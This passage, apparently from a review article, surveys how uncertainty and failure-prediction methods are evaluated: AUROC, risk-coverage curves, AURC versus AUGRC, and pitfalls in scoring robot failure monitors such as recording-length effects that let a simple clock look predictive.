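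$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

The ten-answer example has 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one wrong answer and one right answer. For both classifiers, the wrong answer is more uncertain in 14 of these pairs, so each has an AUROC of 14/16, or 0.875.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed AUROC as a standard score for detecting a network's errors and for detecting inputs from a different source than its training data. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2016 paper coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". It also made this detection easier to test by using images from one existing data set as the unfamiliar inputs for a network trained on another.

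Their results show that average confidence on unseen classes can be misleading. A network trained on handwritten digits gave images of printed characters an average confidence of 92%, although most of the characters belonged to none of its classes. By the Oxford group's measure, this network would look almost as bad as LogitBoost. But it was usually even more confident about handwritten digits, and its confidence separated the two kinds of image with an AUROC of 0.85.

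AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 answers, and a threshold flags 90% of the mistakes and 10% of the right answers. This would be a good point on an ROC curve, but only 90 of the 1,080 alarms would be real. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common errors are. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.93 and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.43, compared with 0.50 and 0.05 for a random score.

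Jaeger and colleagues raised a different objection. AUROC measures only how well confidence scores separate a classifier's errors from its right answers, so a method that changes the classifier also changes the errors it is tested on. Suppose one classifier makes 5 errors in 100 answers and has an AUROC of 0.80. Another makes 15 errors in 100 answers. Five are as hard to detect as the first classifier's, and it is less certain about the other 10 than about any of its right answers. Its AUROC is (5 × 0.80 + 10 × 1)/15, or about 0.93, although it is wrong three times as often.

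The choice of measure also affected how ConfidNet, a failure predictor that adds a trained confidence estimate to a network, compared with Monte Carlo dropout. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But dropout had made its network more accurate, and dropout did better on both data sets when Jaeger and colleagues used a measure that includes accuracy.

### Risk and coverage

That measure comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that can decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a classifier by its coverage and its selective risk, the error rate among the answers it accepts. A curve of risk against coverage shows every available trade-off. In the ten-answer example, both classifiers have a risk of 0 at a coverage of 0.6, 1/9 at 0.9 and 1/5 at full coverage.

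Geifman and El-Yaniv also gave a method for choosing the limit. A developer sets a maximum error rate, and the program sorts labelled held-out examples by confidence. It tries a limit in the middle and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted answers. If the bound is below the maximum, the program tries accepting more answers. Otherwise, it tries accepting fewer. With a maximum of 1% on CIFAR-10, the program accepted 78.6% of new test images and misclassified 0.92% of those.

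Establishing a low error rate takes many examples. If none of *m* accepted examples is wrong, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*), which is about 1% for 300 examples and about 0.1% for 3,000. The bound holds only if the examples are independent, and neighbouring frames of the Paris video are not.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied this kind of guarantee to five uncertainty scores for one network trained on CIFAR-10. Entropy predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.923. Combining it with softmax confidence and a distance in the network's features lowered this to 0.881. With 1,000 labelled images for choosing the limit and a maximum error rate of 5%, a limit on entropy accepted 84.8% of test images and a limit on the combination accepted 80.6%. With 250 labelled images, no limit on the combination met the requirement. The observed error rates were about 2%, well below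 the maximum, because the bound allows for the chance that a small sample contains unusually few errors.

### Which mistakes should count most?

To compare methods without choosing a coverage, researchers often average the selective risk over all coverages. The result is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. In the ten-answer example it is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left(0+0+0+0+0+0+\frac{1}{7}+\frac{1}{8}+\frac{1}{9}+\frac{2}{10}\right) \approx 0.058$$

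Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main score for failure detection because it reflects both accuracy and ranking. Two years later, three of them co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), which argued that AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident mistakes and recommended replacing it.

With *n* answers ranked from most to least confident, a mistake at rank *k* adds the following amount to AURC:

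$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{1}{j}$$

With 1,000 answers, moving a mistake from rank 1 to rank 10 lowers AURC by 0.0028. Moving one from rank 501 to rank 1,000 lowers it by 0.0007, although the second move corrects the order of far more pairs.

Traub and colleagues proposed the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve, AUGRC. It divides the number of accepted mistakes by the number of all answers, whether accepted or not. The weight of a mistake then falls in a straight line with its rank. If *a* is the classifier's accuracy,

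$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The score is the rate of undetected failures averaged over all coverages, where lower is better. The classifier with 5 errors in 100 answers gets 0.011 and the one with 15 gets 0.020, so the more accurate classifier scores better despite its lower AUROC.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six data sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and lower AUROC scored better on AURC, largely because a few of the other method's 446 failures had high confidence. Those images were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may partly measure labelling errors.

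For a robot, AURC's heavy weight on confident mistakes is not obviously a flaw, since the Oxford group feared those mistakes most. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC but kept a version of AURC for a similar reason, because it focused on low coverage. The two metrics ranked methods similarly there, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Shin and Kim report AURC, AUGRC and AUROC together. They subtract from AURC the value for a perfect ranking with the same number of errors, though Traub and colleagues note that the difference still depends somewhat on accuracy.

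None of these scores, as researchers usually calculate them, distinguishes a missed traffic light from a needless stop. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, proves that two systems can have the same AURC but different penalties for their mistakes. In the ten-answer example, suppose one of the two mistakes carries a penalty of 1,000 and the other a penalty of 1. If the more serious mistake is the more confident one, at rank 7, the penalty per answer, averaged over all coverages, is about 40. Swapping the two mistakes lowers it to about 10 but leaves AURC at 0.058.

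Even a ranking score can depend on how a program stores its numbers. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, so the program could no longer rank those answers against each other. For one CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for errors was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit, a larger difference than many published improvements.

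### Clocks that look like failure predictors

Robot monitors are harder to score because they watch an attempt over time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists AUROC, alarm time and balanced accuracy among the usual measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed attempts with an alarm and the share of successful attempts without one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* counts an attempt as having an alarm if one occurs at any step.

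*EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a clock can do well on such a test. Recordings often stop when the robot succeeds, while failed attempts continue to a time limit. In one example, a successful attempt to push a chair ended at step 16, and a failed one ran to step 48. An alarm set for step 24 would go off only in the failed attempt, so it would classify both correctly without using a camera.

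Li and colleagues ran such a clock on the five tasks used to test FIPER, the monitor that combines unfamiliar scenes with uncertain actions. The clock's balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four. On PushT, the clock scored 0.971 and FIPER 0.712. To check the cause, they recorded 816 new attempts with a different robot model and changed only the rule for when a recording ends. This raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.965.

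The lengths of the recordings alone determine how well a clock can do. Its balanced accuracy cannot exceed

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + D^{+})$$

where *D*⁺ is the largest amount by which the share of successes that have ended exceeds the share of failures that have ended, at any one step. If 90% of successes but only 10% of failures have ended by some step, and the gap is never larger, the ceiling is 0.9. Li and colleagues calculated a ceiling of at least 0.76 for 21 of 25 published sets of recordings.

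One remedy is to compare only attempts still running at the same step, where the clock always scores 0.5. A quarter of the way through the longest attempts, FIPER scored 0.533 on PushT and 0.669 on a pretzel-folding task. A second remedy is to score early alarms higher, and on that measure the clock was never significantly better than FIPER. FIPER therefore detects something besides elapsed time on some tasks, but its full-length score on PushT is poor evidence of early warning.

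The length of recordings also matters on real robots. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports a monitor whose median AUROC in simulation was 0.86 to 1.00, even with as few attempts as the real-robot tests had. On the real robot, it was 0.70 on one task and 0.60 on another. The paper attributes the gap to an operator who stopped failing attempts early, so that only 9% to 14% of the images from those attempts came after the failure began, compared with about 65% in simulation.

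When results from different scenes are combined, a score can have a high AUROC because it separates easy scenes from hard ones, even if it cannot rank a robot's options within a scene. *Beyond End-Task Success* (2026) studied robots that reuse the stored experience that looks most similar to the current scene. When only appearance changed, visual similarity predicted success with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96 over all pairs of experiences and scenes, but it was still a weak guide to which experience to reuse.

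### Evaluation habits then and now

Researchers now match accuracy more strictly before comparing uncertainty. The Oxford group's classifiers had similar *F*₁ scores but made different mistakes, and the GPCs missed more traffic lights. Gogulapati, and Shin and Kim, instead compare several uncertainty scores on the same trained network's answers, so each score is tested on the same errors. This is now routine for scores that developers add after training. It is impossible for methods that change the network itself, which is why Jaeger and colleagues wanted a measure that includes accuracy.

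Tests on unseen classes are also routine, but mostly in research on out-of-distribution detection. They improve on the 2013 road sign test by including familiar images. But Jaeger and colleagues found that the usual version treats every familiar image as one the system should accept, even if the classifier gets it wrong, so a score is penalized for correctly flagging those mistakes. They proposed leaving misclassified familiar images out of these tests.

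In their own benchmark, methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best on images very unlike the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Softmax confidence generally did better on altered images of known classes. A test with only one kind of failure can therefore favour a method that does badly on the other. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) report in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that most research still treats errors and unfamiliar inputs as separate problems. They propose measures for classifiers that use two scores at once, an approach similar to the pair of checks in Chernova and Veloso's robot.

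Resampling of test images has improved, but not every study repeats training. Grimmett and colleagues retrained their road sign classifiers ten times with new images and features. Traub and colleagues used networks from several training runs, drew 500 new test sets at random from each original one, and checked whether the differences between methods were significant. Resampling the test images measures the effect of which images were chosen, but not the effect of chance in training. Gogulapati trained only one network and acknowledged this as a limitation. Training time is unlikely to have been the reason, since one run took 47 minutes.

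Researchers also now take more care not to split related images between fitting and test data. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) divided its data by patient, fitted its combined scores on one half, and tested them on the other half and at outside hospitals. The equivalent for road signs would have been to divide the images by physical sign and then test in another country. Robot experiments are often too small for such splits. The best real-robot monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* had an AUROC of 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00.

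Early papers varied in how much they reported about runtime, and recent papers still do. Grimmett and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they had not yet considered computing requirements, while the pedestrian study timed most of its detectors. Shin and Kim report that their score adds about 50 microseconds per image and needs 0.6 gigabytes of stored features. The standard measures do not include runtime. Jaeger and colleagues ranked softmax confidence from one pass through a network alongside dropout scores from 50 passes, and AURC does not reflect that difference.

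Few researchers in either period tested whether uncertainty estimates improved later decisions. The 2013 introspection paper did not. The crossover experiment did measure the effect on learning, and the drone researchers measured distance flown. Most papers on image classifiers now report nothing beyond the risk-coverage curve. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* scored its monitors on recorded attempts, where an alarm cannot change what the robot does. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) goes further by scoring its alarms at the thresholds a robot would use, separately from the ranking of its scores.

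The best recent tests of decisions are stronger than the early ones. The 2026 experiment in which simulated robots asked an expert for help included a control that asked equally often but at random. The drone flights had no such control. Such tests remain rare, however. Li and colleagues distinguish evidence that a monitor predicts failure from evidence that acting on its alarms helps, and conclude that the latter is still missing for the monitors they audited. They call for experiments that measure the outcomes and drawbacks of responding, including the harm from responding wrongly or too late.
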